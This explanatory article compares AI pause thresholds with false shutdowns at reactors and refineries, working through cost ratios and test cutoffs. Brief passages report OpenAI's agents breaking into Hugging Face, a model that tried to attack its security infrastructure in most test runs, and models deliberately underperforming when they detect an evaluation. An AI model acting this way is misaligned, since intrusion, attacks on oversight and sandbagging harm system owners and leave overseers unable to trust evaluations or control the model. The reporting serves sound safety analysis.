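# The Commercial Cost of False Alarms and the Pressure to Raise AI Pause Thresholds

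## What counts as a false alarm when AI development is paused?

An AI pause is a halt to the training, internal use or release of an AI model for safety reasons. Most of the leading developers have said in writing that they would pause under some conditions, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did so in the summer of 2026. Developers need a trigger for deciding when to pause, and a trigger based on imperfect evidence will sometimes go off when nothing is wrong. The developer then loses time, revenue and perhaps its lead over rivals without making anyone safer. Nuclear engineers have long dealt with the same problem, and much of their vocabulary also applies to AI pauses.

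### A reactor that stopped for nothing

On August 13, 2014, reactor 3 at the Indian Point plant in Buchanan, New York, shut down automatically from full power, although nothing was wrong with the core. Plant operator Entergy's report to the regulator, *Automatic Reactor Trip as a Result of Meeting the Trip Logic* (2014), attributes the shutdown to a spurious electrical spike that lasted no more than 30 milliseconds.

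The circuit guards against overheating. It has four independent channels, one for each coolant loop, which use a temperature difference in the loop to measure the reactor's power. Each channel trips if its reading exceeds a limit, which engineers call a setpoint. If two of the four channels trip, the reactor shuts down. That morning technicians had tripped one channel for an eight-hour calibration and then gone on a break, so a single spike in any of the other three was enough to shut down the reactor.

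A shutdown like this, with no dangerous condition behind it, is a spurious trip. Under the reporting guide of the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, a signal is valid if it responds to actual plant conditions that call for the safety system, and invalid otherwise. The guide also states that safety systems should work properly when needed and "should not be challenged frequently or unnecessarily".

These expectations pull against each other, as the reactor next door shows. Unit 2 at Indian Point has a bypass that takes a channel under test out of the count, so that two of the remaining three must trip before the reactor stops. The bypass would have prevented the shutdown of August 13. It also means that in a real emergency during a test, two working channels have to catch the danger where one would have done. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over some period each channel has a 1 in 100 chance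 of a false spike, and in an emergency a 1 in 100 chance of failing to respond, independently of the others:

| Rule while one channel is under test | Chance of a spurious trip | Chance of missing a real emergency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one of the other three | about 3 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Any two of the other three | about 3 in 10,000 | about 3 in 10,000 |

Under the safety–availability tradeoff, making a given detector less likely to miss danger also makes it more likely to stop the plant needlessly. Better instruments can reduce both kinds of error at once.

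Choosing a setpoint involves the same tradeoff. US federal regulations (eCFR) require a setting at which automatic action corrects an abnormal situation before the plant exceeds a safety limit. The setpoint therefore has to be some way short of that limit, so some trips will be valid in the NRC's sense even though the plant would have stayed within the limit without them.

### Thresholds and pauses in AI

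AI's closest equivalent to reactor protection rules is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards or pauses. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies. Nine of the policies contain capability thresholds, which describe model abilities that would pose a severe risk, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon.

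Developers could base their thresholds on training compute or estimated risk instead of capability. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the three. The computing power used in training is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. Risk itself would be the most direct measure, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably. Capability is a compromise between the two, and a framework that uses it, like the circuit at Indian Point, measures a stand-in for what it is meant to prevent.

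When a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer must usually have certain safeguards in place, and it pauses only if they are not ready. The pause threshold, the level of measured danger at which a developer has said it will pause, therefore depends on the safeguards as well as the model, and a developer can honestly avoid a pause by building the safeguards early. Some pause thresholds are also vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks down the coding-AI company Magic for promising to delay or pause development "in the worst case" without giving an explicit threshold.

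What stops in a pause varies too. OpenAI's summer of 2026 happens to supply an example of each kind:

- **Training.** After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).
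- **Internal use.** It also stopped running its frontier models inside its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet.
- **Release.** It held back Astra, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, until September 3, the date of OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) thought this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

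These pauses guard against different dangers. Holding back a release keeps a model away from outsiders who would misuse it, but doesn't prevent theft from the developer's servers or misbehavior by the model during training. METR found conditions for halting release in nine policies and for halting development in eight. Pauses on internal use have been less established, though California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, now requires large developers to describe how they review their safeguards before using a model extensively in-house.

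### Raising the bar, the proof or the scope

A pause is false if continuing would have been safe. The opposite error is a missed pause, where the developer continues when it needed to stop. Without a better detector, a developer can reduce false pauses in three ways.

A developer can raise the threshold, so that a model must be more capable before a pause is triggered. Weak testing can have the same effect without any change to the published policy, because a test that scores a model ten points too low in effect raises the threshold by ten points. METR warns that evaluations may significantly underestimate a model's dangerous capabilities unless testers make a dedicated effort to draw them out, and it found a commitment to do so in only seven of the twelve policies.

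A developer can also raise the standard of proof, which is how sure it must be that the model has crossed the threshold before it acts. The equivalent on a reactor is requiring two channels where one used to be enough. Suppose a developer promises to pause training if a model can carry out half of a set of cyberattack tasks, and its test has a margin of error of ten points either way. Without changing that published threshold, the developer could pause at a score of 40 percent if it acts whenever it cannot rule out a crossing, at 50 percent if it waits until a crossing is more likely than not, or at 60 percent if it wants to be confident.

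OpenAI required little proof before tightening controls on Astra in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI acted because it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the highest level of cyber capability in its framework. Its newer monitoring rules for training are stricter still. When the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive. Rules this definite may be unusual. In February 2025, the Frontier Model Forum still listed how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold as an open question.

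Finally, a developer can narrow what the pause covers. In its August 7 announcement, OpenAI paused only those internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. Narrow pauses are hard for outsiders to judge, since the dangerous work could continue under another name. But stopping a few workloads also costs less, so a developer can do it on weaker evidence. This may remove some of the reason for raising the threshold.

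### Where the comparison with a reactor strains

A reactor that trips stops earning at once, even if the fault is well away from the core. Finland's Olkiluoto 3 stopped in November 2023 because of a bad temperature measurement in the generator's cooling system, and its owner expected about two days without production, according to AFP's *Europe's largest nuclear reactor offline after glitch* (2023). A training pause, by contrast, leaves existing products on sale. OpenAI continued work on customer-facing products and other research during its pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A pause could in principle even leave more computing power for customers. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models several proposals for slowing a frontier developer, and under one of them all of its compute serves customers while research stops.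 The cost of a training pause comes later, when the next model is late. The cost comes sooner when a developer halts internal use, because developers use their own models to do research. Holding back a release postpones new sales, but the older models go on selling.

Pausing AI training also provides less complete protection than tripping a reactor. When a reactor trips, control rods end the chain reaction and leave only decay heat to remove. Gan separates the danger of advancing to a stronger model from the danger of having the current models in use. A pause on capability research removes the first danger while it lasts, but the second continues. So an AI developer that pauses training gives up less immediate income than a plant operator that shuts down a reactor, but also gains less immediate safety.

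A larger difference is how much anyone can find out afterwards. Entergy completed an evaluation the day after the trip at Indian Point, and investigators found no change in temperature, pressure or measured power before the trip. According to Daily Voice's *Indian Point 3 Nuclear Power Plant Returns To Service, Entergy Says*, the reactor was running again on August 15. In October, Entergy still could not name the root cause of the spike, and a related alarm had gone off twice since the restart, but there was no doubt that the trip was spurious.

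With an AI pause, that question becomes two questions. The first is whether the model had really crossed the threshold, which a developer can check, at least roughly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that further tests confirmed Astra met the critical level, so the August alarm was valid by the NRC's kind of test. The second question, which decides whether a pause was false, is whether continuing would have done any harm. A model that crossed the threshold might have sat in a badly secured research cluster for a month without incident, but once development is paused, nobody can observe whether it would have.

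Simulation helps only a little in judging whether a pause was a false alarm. OpenAI built tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving their assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56 percent of runs without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra's clean record could mean that the pause was unnecessary, but it could equally be a result of the pause, which OpenAI used partly to strengthen its alignment training, the part of training meant to make models behave as intended. The published figures don't show which explanation is right. The developer can see the delay more clearly than any benefit, which probably makes pauses look more wasteful in hindsight than they were. The same ambiguity would make it impossible to show that a developer had paused far too readily.

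An AI developer that pauses may also find, when it resumes, that a rival has the better model. By contrast, when Indian Point 3 goes down for two days, other plants sell somewhat more electricity, but the reactor sells the same product to the same grid when it restarts. The developer's loss is positional, meaning that its rivals gain what it loses, so it is not in itself a loss to society. Gan cites estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader's frontier halted. A two-week pause is about 4 percent of that year. These estimates are for countries, though, and the gap between two companies in the same country may be much smaller. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) says a key advantage of a single government-run project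 is that it could set one standard for pausing without worrying that the least careful company would pull ahead.

The last difference is who controls the trigger. Federal rules constrain the setpoint at Indian Point, and the relays act within milliseconds, before anyone can weigh the lost revenue. AI developers mostly write their own thresholds, and people inside the company decide whether a model has crossed them. At OpenAI, for example, the framework that METR surveyed leaves the final decision on release to the chief executive or someone they designate. Commercial pressure can therefore affect both how the company writes its policy and how it responds to test results.

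### The claim

The central claim is that developers would be expected to raise their pause thresholds if false pauses are expensive for them and they control the trigger. "Thresholds" is meant loosely here, since the same pressure could lead to a higher standard of proof or a narrower pause. These incentives could have this effect without anyone acting in bad faith.

OpenAI's products already show a small version of this pressure. OpenAI shipped Astra with monitors that stop tasks when they detect apparent misuse or unauthorized behavior, and warned customers that these would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. It also said it would keep calibrating the monitors to reduce unnecessary interruptions. That could mean making them more accurate or just raising the threshold at which they stop a task.

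A false pause can also harm the public. OpenAI argues that models like Astra should help defenders find and fix security holes before attackers do. If that is right, a needless delay leaves those holes open for longer. A threshold can therefore be too low, in which case a developer that raised it would be correcting a mistake.

The August pauses seem to be only weak evidence against the claim. OpenAI stopped work on Astra because of a danger it could not rule out, but this was one company, and its own agents had broken into someone else's systems a few weeks earlier, which made the harm from failing to pause unusually easy to picture.

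## How do the costs of a false alarm set the threshold?

Suppose a developer has finished a model and must decide whether to release it now or hold it back for a few months. Let *p* be the probability that releasing it now would be dangerous, *F* the cost of a false pause and *M* the cost of a missed one. If the developer releases the model, its expected cost is *pM*. If it pauses the release, its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Pausing is cheaper when *pM* exceeds (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to:

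*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a missed pause is 9 times as costly as a false one, the developer should pause when the chance of danger reaches 10 percent. If it is 99 times as costly, the threshold falls to 1 percent. The same rule works for pauses on training or internal use, with different values of *F* and *M*.

Each cost is the difference between the outcomes of pausing and continuing. Even a justified pause delays the model, so *M* is the harm the pause prevents minus the cost of the delay. If a pause would prevent only half of the harm, only that half counts toward *M*.

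The rule comes from signal detection theory. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, asked how an observer of a fluctuating voltage should decide whether it is pure noise or noise plus a signal. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, credit them with the general formula for the best cutoff, which depends on how common the signal is, the benefits of being right and the costs of being wrong.

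Doctors reason in a similar way. According to *Assessment of Diagnostic Technology*, many physicians say they would give anticoagulant drugs to a patient who cannot safely have the definitive test for a blood clot in the lungs, even if the chance of a clot were 5 to 10 percent. A 5 percent threshold implies that leaving a clot untreated is 19 times as bad as treating a patient who has none. It also means most patients treated near the threshold don't have a clot.

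*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AI releases. It defines *L* as the cost of deploying an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. The developer should release the model only if the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than 1 to *L*. This is the formula above, written in odds instead of probabilities.

### An invented example

The figures here are invented, and later calculations reuse them. Suppose a false pause costs society $2 billion, mostly because customers get a useful model late, and a missed pause costs society $1,000 billion. For simplicity, suppose the developer bears the whole $2 billion and also loses $8 billion of business to rivals that don't pause. After a missed pause, the developer bears only $50 billion of the harm, since most of it falls on other people.

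| | Society | Developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of a false pause (*F*) | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| Cost of a missed pause (*M*) | $1,000 billion | $50 billion |
| Threshold, *F* / (*F* + *M*) | 0.2% | 16.7% |

The private threshold is about 84 times the social threshold. Lost business alone would raise the threshold from 0.2 to 1 percent, and the developer's limited share of the harm alone would raise it to 3.8 percent. The two effects roughly multiply. In this example the limited share of the harm matters more, but that depends on the figures.

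Society's column omits the $8 billion because it is a positional loss, which the developer's rivals gain. The same effect occurs in reverse when a new firm enters a market. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) shows that if a new firm causes existing firms to produce less, its entry is worth more to the firm than to society, because part of its revenue is business taken from others.

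Some value is usually lost when customers move to a rival, because some will find its model a poor substitute and others will go without. In the example, these losses belong in the $2 billion. A pause could also add danger if it lets a less careful rival take the lead. But a developer that counts its whole commercial loss as the cost of pausing to society overstates that cost, in this example by a factor of five.

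### From a probability to a test score

A developer has to estimate *p* from test results, and safe and dangerous models can produce the same result. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with eye pressure and glaucoma. In their stylized figures, normal eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either.

Tests for dangerous AI capabilities probably overlap a good deal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, explains that capability thresholds can be fairly abstract, and that ethics or cost may rule out testing the dangerous task from end to end. For example, a developer can check whether a model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen, but that doesn't show whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with the model's help, which the developer can't check.

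Suppose the invented example also includes a test, and 1 percent of models are dangerous, so the odds of danger before testing are 1 to 99. Test scores are normally distributed within each group, safe and dangerous, with the same standard deviation and averages two standard deviations apart.

Society wants a pause whenever the odds of danger are above 1 to 500, so it should pause a release even when the test score is nearly five times as likely to come from a safe model as from a dangerous one. The developer wants to pause only when the odds are above 1 to 5, so it waits for a score about 20 times as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a safe one. The social cutoff is 0.2 standard deviations above the average score for safe models, and the private cutoff is 2.5 standard deviations above it.

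The table shows what happens to 1,000 models, of which 10 are dangerous. It also includes a better test, with averages three standard deviations apart.

| Test | Threshold | Safe models paused | Dangerous models missed | Share of pauses that are false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 standard deviations | Social, 0.2% | 420 (42%) | 0.35 (3.5%) | 98% |
| 2 standard deviations | Private, 16.7% | 6 (0.6%) | 6.9 (69%) | 67% |
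| 3 standard deviations | Social, 0.2% | 167 (17%) | 0.2 (2%) | 94% |
| 3 standard deviations | Private, 16.7% | 6 (0.6%) | 3.1 (31%) | 47% |

With the first test, a developer that sets its threshold by its own costs releases more than two thirds of the dangerous models. If it adopted the social threshold, its own expected cost would rise from about $0.4 billion to $4.2 billion per model, nearly all of it from false pauses. Society's expected cost would fall from $6.9 billion to $1.2 billion. In this example, holding back every model without testing it would cost society about $2 billion per model, which is still less than if the developer tested them and used the private threshold.

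The two thresholds also imply different defaults. Before any test, the chance of danger is 1 percent. That is above the social threshold, so society would hold the model back until a test cleared it. The developer would release the model unless a test indicated danger, because 1 percent is below the private threshold. Many arguments about whether a developer has enough evidence to pause may be about which default is right.

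### Why most pauses should be false

At the social threshold, about 98 percent of pauses are false. This rate results from the danger being rare and a miss being very expensive, not from a faulty alarm. Society pays for about 44 false pauses for each correct one. The false pauses cost $2 billion each, or about $87 billion in total, and the correct one averts a loss of $1,000 billion.

Medical screening shows the same pattern. Swets and colleagues describe a company that tests its employees for HIV when about 3 in 1,000 are infected. Only 13 percent of employees who test positive on both a screening test and a confirmatory test have the virus. The tests are fairly accurate, but there are so many uninfected people that even a small error rate produces more false positives than true ones.

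A developer whose pauses were mostly false therefore can't conclude from this alone that its threshold is too low. It would also need to know how many false pauses to expect, which depends on the costs, the accuracy of the test and how rare dangerous models are. In August 2026, OpenAI acted because it could not rule out a critical level of cyber capability. That standard is more cautious than ordinary proof, and it would be the right one if the costs were similar to those in the example.

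Still, a rule that stops 42 percent of safe releases might be abandoned. For aircraft inspection, Swets and colleagues note that low base rates tend to produce an unworkable number of false positives, even when missing a cracked wing could kill many passengers. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists a related danger for AI, that people will decide an early pause was pointless and be less willing to pause when it would help. The formula treats each decision separately, so it leaves out this danger unless *F* includes the lost credibility. Including it would raise the social threshold somewhat.

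### Better tests help, but leave a gap

With the better test, false alarms at the social threshold fall from 42 to 17 percent, and misses fall from 3.5 to 2 percent. At the private threshold, misses fall from 69 to 31 percent. Society and the developer both gain a lot, without any argument about costs. But the developer still misses about 15 times as many dangerous models as society would, because the test doesn't change the losses either would suffer from an error.

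Kaur's results suggest that the way to get there is to use tests that separate safe from dangerous models more sharply, rather than larger tests. Kaur gives an illustrative calculation for an expert attack that draws out the harmful behavior 90 percent of the time if a model is dangerous and 10 percent of the time if it is acceptable. If a dangerous model answers 1 fixed prompt in 1,000 harmfully and an acceptable one answers 1 in 2,000 harmfully, one failed attack provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless answers. An attack that succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous models and 85 percent of acceptable ones gives the tester very little evidence, even though its success rate against dangerous models is the same.

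These calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in testing as in use. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform when they detect an evaluation, so a clean result is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

Developers have a commercial reason to improve their tests, since better tests reduce their own losses. In the example, moving from the first test to the second saves the developer about $0.2 billion per model and saves society about $0.65 billion. A developer that invests in testing only for its own benefit will therefore probably invest too little.

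### How large is the harm?

The social threshold of 0.2 percent depends on a missed pause costing $1,000 billion. If it cost only $20 billion, the threshold would be 9 percent, and the best cutoff on the first test would let through 56 percent of dangerous models. The basic case for high thresholds is that a missed pause would cost relatively little. Even if the developer bore the whole $20 billion, the $8 billion of lost business would raise its own threshold to 33 percent.

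Legal definitions of catastrophic risk give a possible lower end for the cost of a missed pause. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that California's SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If a missed pause cost exactly $1 billion, a $2 billion pause would be worthwhile only if danger were at least 67 percent likely. So an event can legally count as a catastrophe without justifying a low pause threshold.

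Anterola and colleagues also estimate the harm from AI-assisted hacking. They start from about $500 billion a year in harm from global cybercrime, with a 90 percent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and model a system that can carry out an entire network intrusion. To keep the extra expected harm below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access. That implies roughly $67 billion a year in extra harm with public access, although the paper's inputs are largely its authors' own illustrative assumptions. If a missed pause led to one year of harm at that level, the social threshold would be about 3 percent.

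The estimates grow much larger when many people might die. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the roughly $10 million that US policymakers place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. The $1,000 billion in the example equals 100,000 deaths, and the deaths of all 340 million or so Americans would equal a loss of about $3,400 trillion.

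| Cost of a missed pause | What it corresponds to | Social threshold if *F* is $2 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | Damage line in SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 67% |
| $20 billion | Invented low case | 9% |
| $67 billion | A year of extra hacking harm, implied by Anterola and colleagues | 3% |
| $1,000 billion | The main example, or 100,000 deaths at Jones's value | 0.2% |
| $3,400 trillion | Deaths of all Americans at Jones's value | Less than 1 in a million |

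The range is so wide that people who agree on the formula can reach opposite conclusions about whether to pause. It also suggests that using a single threshold for every danger makes little sense. Pausing a model that might help criminals steal more money and pausing one that might escape human control are justified at very different probabilities.

Jones compares the problem with COVID-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to address a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent. In most of the cases Jones models, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified, even with no value placed on future generations. That supports a large *M*, but it doesn't show that pausing is the best way to spend the money.

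### When the delay itself costs lives

The other way to defend a high threshold is to argue that *F* is far larger than $2 billion. Bostrom, a philosopher, makes this argument for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that worked as intended could prevent most of these deaths. At Jones's $10 million per life, one day's deaths come to $1.7 trillion. If a pause postponed the end of aging and disease by even a day, the $2 billion in the example would be negligible by comparison.

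Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People have on average 40 more years to live without it and 1,400 with it, if all goes well. Launching therefore increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. This threshold comes from the same formula with different inputs. Each person loses 1,360 years from a wrong refusal to launch and 40 from a wrong launch, and 1,360 divided by 1,400 is 97 percent.

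That figure applies to a permanent refusal, however, and a pause is temporary. The main harm of a one-year pause that is certain to remove the danger is that some people die while waiting. Such a pause is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is greater than the share of people who would die during the year. That share is about 2.5 percent in Bostrom's model, which spreads deaths evenly over time, and under 1 percent at the actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day. So the same assumptions that produce a threshold of 97 percent for giving up superintelligence produce one of a few percent or less for a one-year pause that removes the danger.

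The threshold depends on how much of the danger a year's delay would remove. If it removed only a tenth, the threshold in Bostrom's model would rise to about 20 percent. Bostrom's fuller calculations usually favor delays of less than ten years, and often a pause of months or a few years once the system exists and researchers can study it directly. Slow safety progress can favor an earlier launch, because waiting then does little to reduce the danger.

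Gan finds that a pause on capability research could increase risk. If researchers learn nothing during the pause and computing power stays fixed, the pause only adds time in which existing models can do harm. If computing power keeps growing, the developer restarts with more of it and passes through later, more dangerous stages faster. That can reduce total exposure, but in Gan's main comparison it does so only if the pause starts before about month 13. Later pauses add more risk than they remove. When a pause increases risk overall, *M* is negative and no probability of danger would justify pausing.

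### Harm that cannot be undone

Bostrom's model counts only people alive now. He notes that his earlier work found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if the aim includes the interests of all future generations. The reasoning is that a delay postpones the benefits of technology, whereas extinction permanently rules out a long future. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, which opposes this reasoning, calls it the intellectual foundation of the case for treating extinction risks as special.

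If future generations count in full, *M* becomes so large that the formula recommends pausing at almost any probability, provided the pause helps. Some readers will see this as a reason to pause and others as a reason to distrust the calculation. Haggstrom's *full speed ahead*, a critical reply to Bostrom, calls accelerating AI "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. The disagreement is at least partly about whose lives to count, so better tests of a model will not settle it.

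The gap between private and social thresholds also depends on whose interests are counted. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* finds that gambles with a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger risks. A developer's leaders might therefore set the threshold too high even if they had no rivals and expected to die in the catastrophe.

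Irreversibility matters for smaller harms too. A developer can end a pause on release after a week if new tests look good, but it can't recall a model once people have downloaded the weights, the numbers that make the model work. Pausing keeps both options open, which has value beyond the harm it prevents on average. But some pauses are also hard to reverse, and Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium could turn into a permanent ban.

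### Nobody knows how common dangerous models are

The 1 percent base rate in the example is as uncertain as the costs. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, Kaur describes the base rates as contested and largely unmeasured. The social threshold stays at 0.2 percent whatever the base rate is, but the test score that corresponds to it moves a long way:

| Share of models that are dangerous | False alarms among safe models | Misses among dangerous models |
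| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 84% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 42% | 3.5% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 26% |

Swets and colleagues found that makers of HIV tests had ignored this effect. The makers chose their cutoffs for screening donated blood and kept them when doctors began using the tests on groups whose infection rates ranged from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000. With the costs held constant, the strength of evidence required at the best cutoff would vary by a factor of about 3,000 across those groups.

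For AI, the uncertainty makes commercial pressure hard to detect. In the example, the developer requires evidence 100 times as strong as society would. A developer that accepted society's costs in full, but believed that only about 1 model in 10,000 was dangerous, would choose the same cutoff and release the same models. An outsider who sees only the developer's decisions can't tell whether it cares less about the harm or thinks the harm is less likely. The people making the decisions may not be sure either, and it is easier for them to believe the harm is unlikely when that belief saves $10 billion.

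Without an agreed rule, even people with no commercial stake choose very different cutoffs. Swets and colleagues describe a US Air Force study from the 1970s in which technicians at 17 bases looked for cracks in the same 149 metal specimens. Some technicians raised almost no false alarms, while others flagged nearly every uncracked specimen.

### Waiting for more evidence

The developer also has a third option, which is to run another test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for doctors in this position. They should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat above the higher one, and test first between the two. The distance between the thresholds depends on how reliable and risky the test is and on the benefits and risks of the treatment.

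Waiting for evidence about an AI model protects people from a bad result only if the developer holds the model back during testing. A doctor who orders a test usually leaves the patient untreated until the result arrives, but a developer can release a model and keep testing it. When the chance of danger is already above the social threshold, as it is in the example before any test, society would want the testing to happen during a pause.

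Bostrom models launch timing as a policy that responds to test results instead of a fixed delay. Developers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20 percent, launch early if it keeps passing, and hold it back if it keeps failing. In his model, testing improves the expected outcome, sometimes by shortening the delay and sometimes by lowering the risk at launch. Bostrom adds that the value of the tests depends on whether decision-makers let the results change what they do.

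Collecting strong enough evidence to end the pause may take a while. Suppose, as before, that a dangerous model gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one does so half as often. Under Kaur's formula and the costs in the example, society would need about 3,200 harmless answers in a row to justify release, more than the 2,100 prompts in the largest test set Kaur examined. The developer would need none, because the starting probability of danger is already below its threshold.

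Some developers act early because of the delay in testing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that developers can't run evaluations constantly, so a model might cross a threshold between tests. Current practice is to set a safety buffer, measured in months or in effective computing power, and to treat a model as a concern once tests put it that close to the threshold. A wider buffer allows more time between tests but, as with a reactor's setpoint, causes more needless alarms.

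## What have false shutdowns done to safety settings in other industries?

Nuclear plants, refineries and drilling rigs have had decades of false alarms, which provide some evidence of how operators respond. Operators can improve the detector, loosen the setting or stop acting on the alarm. US reactor owners loosened several settings in the 1980s, partly to save money. But some of the original margins were larger than necessary, and the fall in shutdowns since then seems to come more from better equipment than from looser settings. The worst case covered here, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, involved a silenced alarm rather than a higher threshold.

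### What a false shutdown costs

A typical US reactor loses about 23,000 megawatt-hours of output each day it is offline, based on the *Fall 2025 recap* from the trade site NukeWorker, which equates 801 reactor-days offline with roughly 18.3 million megawatt-hours. At an assumed wholesale price of $40 per megawatt-hour, the owner would lose about $0.9 million in sales each day.

How long a reactor stays down varies a lot. Indian Point 3 was running again two days after its spurious trip in 2014. In fall 2025, US reactors had 38 unplanned outages totaling 171 reactor-days, an average of 4.5 days each. Of these outages, 22 were scrams, or rapid reactor shutdowns. The average includes outages that needed repairs, so a typical spurious trip probably keeps a reactor down for less time.

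An unplanned outage can cost a reactor's owner more than lost sales. A reactor's costs are mostly fixed, so the owner saves little while it is idle. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, the plant must also buy replacement power to meet its contracts, typically at a higher price than it would have received for its own. The NRC instead values lost output by comparing market prices with and without the reactor's output and counting the difference, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2021). This is closer to a social cost, since other generators earn much of the revenue that the owner loses.

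Figures for refineries and chemical plants are rougher and come mostly from companies that sell engineering services. Burns & McDonnell's *Avoiding the Dreaded Shutdown* (2018) says an unnecessary shutdown can easily cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Risknowlogy's *Spurious trip level (STL) versus SIL* gives an example scale that runs from €100,000 to €500,000 per false shutdown at the bottom level to €20 million to €50 million at the top. Some of the cost comes after the shutdown, and The Petro Solutions' *What is the Spurious Trip?* mentions dumped or burned-off product, damaged equipment and the time needed to get back to normal throughput.

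A false shutdown can also be dangerous. According to Emerson's *Making refinery safety a top priority*, a typical refinery spends less than 10 percent of its time starting up or shutting down, but 20 to 30 percent of process safety incidents happen then. If those figures are right, incidents are at least two to four times as frequent per hour during startup and shutdown as during normal running. The closest AI parallel is Gan's finding that a paused developer may restart with more computing power and pass through dangerous stages faster.

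### A limit on false trips in the design

IEC 61511, the main international standard for automatic safety systems in refineries and chemical plants, requires designers to specify a maximum allowable rate of false trips for each safety function, such as a sensor that closes a fuel valve when a furnace overheats. Each function also has a target for its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails to act when needed.

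The second figure is necessary because safety systems tend to trip falsely. Engineers design most of them to stop the process if a component fails or the power goes out, which is safe but often unnecessary. Automatic safety systems have generally made catastrophic incidents 10 to 100 times less likely, but they have also increased the number of both real and false trips.

The target for failure on demand depends on how dangerous the process is, whereas the tolerable rate of spurious trips depends largely on money. Risknowlogy notes that this rate varies with a company's finances, its insurance and the cost of stopping and restarting. A designer who expects too many spurious trips is therefore supposed to spend more on hardware, such as extra sensors that vote, rather than accept a less reliable safety function. Cenosco's *SIS Spurious Trip Calculator*, a tool for plant engineers, compares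 the cost of that hardware with the value of the production hours it would save.

Designers can also change the trip itself. A case study in the refining journal PTQ (2025) describes a British refinery with a high-temperature trip on its steam system. Engineers simulated how quickly the temperature would rise after different failures and found that two setpoints and a time delay would let the control system correct milder failures. The plant could then avoid some needless shutdowns and still stop in time for a severe failure.

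This approach doesn't remove all commercial pressure. Some process engineers use cost-benefit analysis to argue for downgrading safety measures, and the company that pays for false trips usually also pays for the analysis. Still, writing down both limits makes it harder for a plant to trade one for the other unnoticed.

### Reactor settings that owners relaxed

The clearest case of cost moving a safety setting comes from reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox, the maker of the Three Mile Island unit that partly melted down in March 1979. A pressure relief valve had stuck open in that accident and let coolant escape. The NRC then required changes to make sure that such valves would rarely open. In 1986 it agreed to reverse part of them:

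| Setting | Before the accident | After the accident | Accepted in 1986 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reactor trips on high pressure | 2,355 psi | 2,300 psi | 2,355 psi |
| Relief valve opens | 2,255 psi | 2,450 psi | 2,450 psi |
| Reactor trips if the turbine trips | No, power is cut back instead | At 20% power and above | At 45% power and above |

The stricter settings worked, but they also caused many more shutdowns. High-pressure trips became about twice as frequent as before the accident, counting the new turbine-related trips, according to the NRC evaluation circulated by Pastis (1986) in *Acceptance of Babcock & Wilcox Topical Reports BAW-1890 and BAW-1893 for Reference*. Most of these trips were probably responses to a real rise in pressure or a real turbine stop, so they were not strictly spurious. They were unnecessary only in that the relief valve would have stayed shut without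 them.

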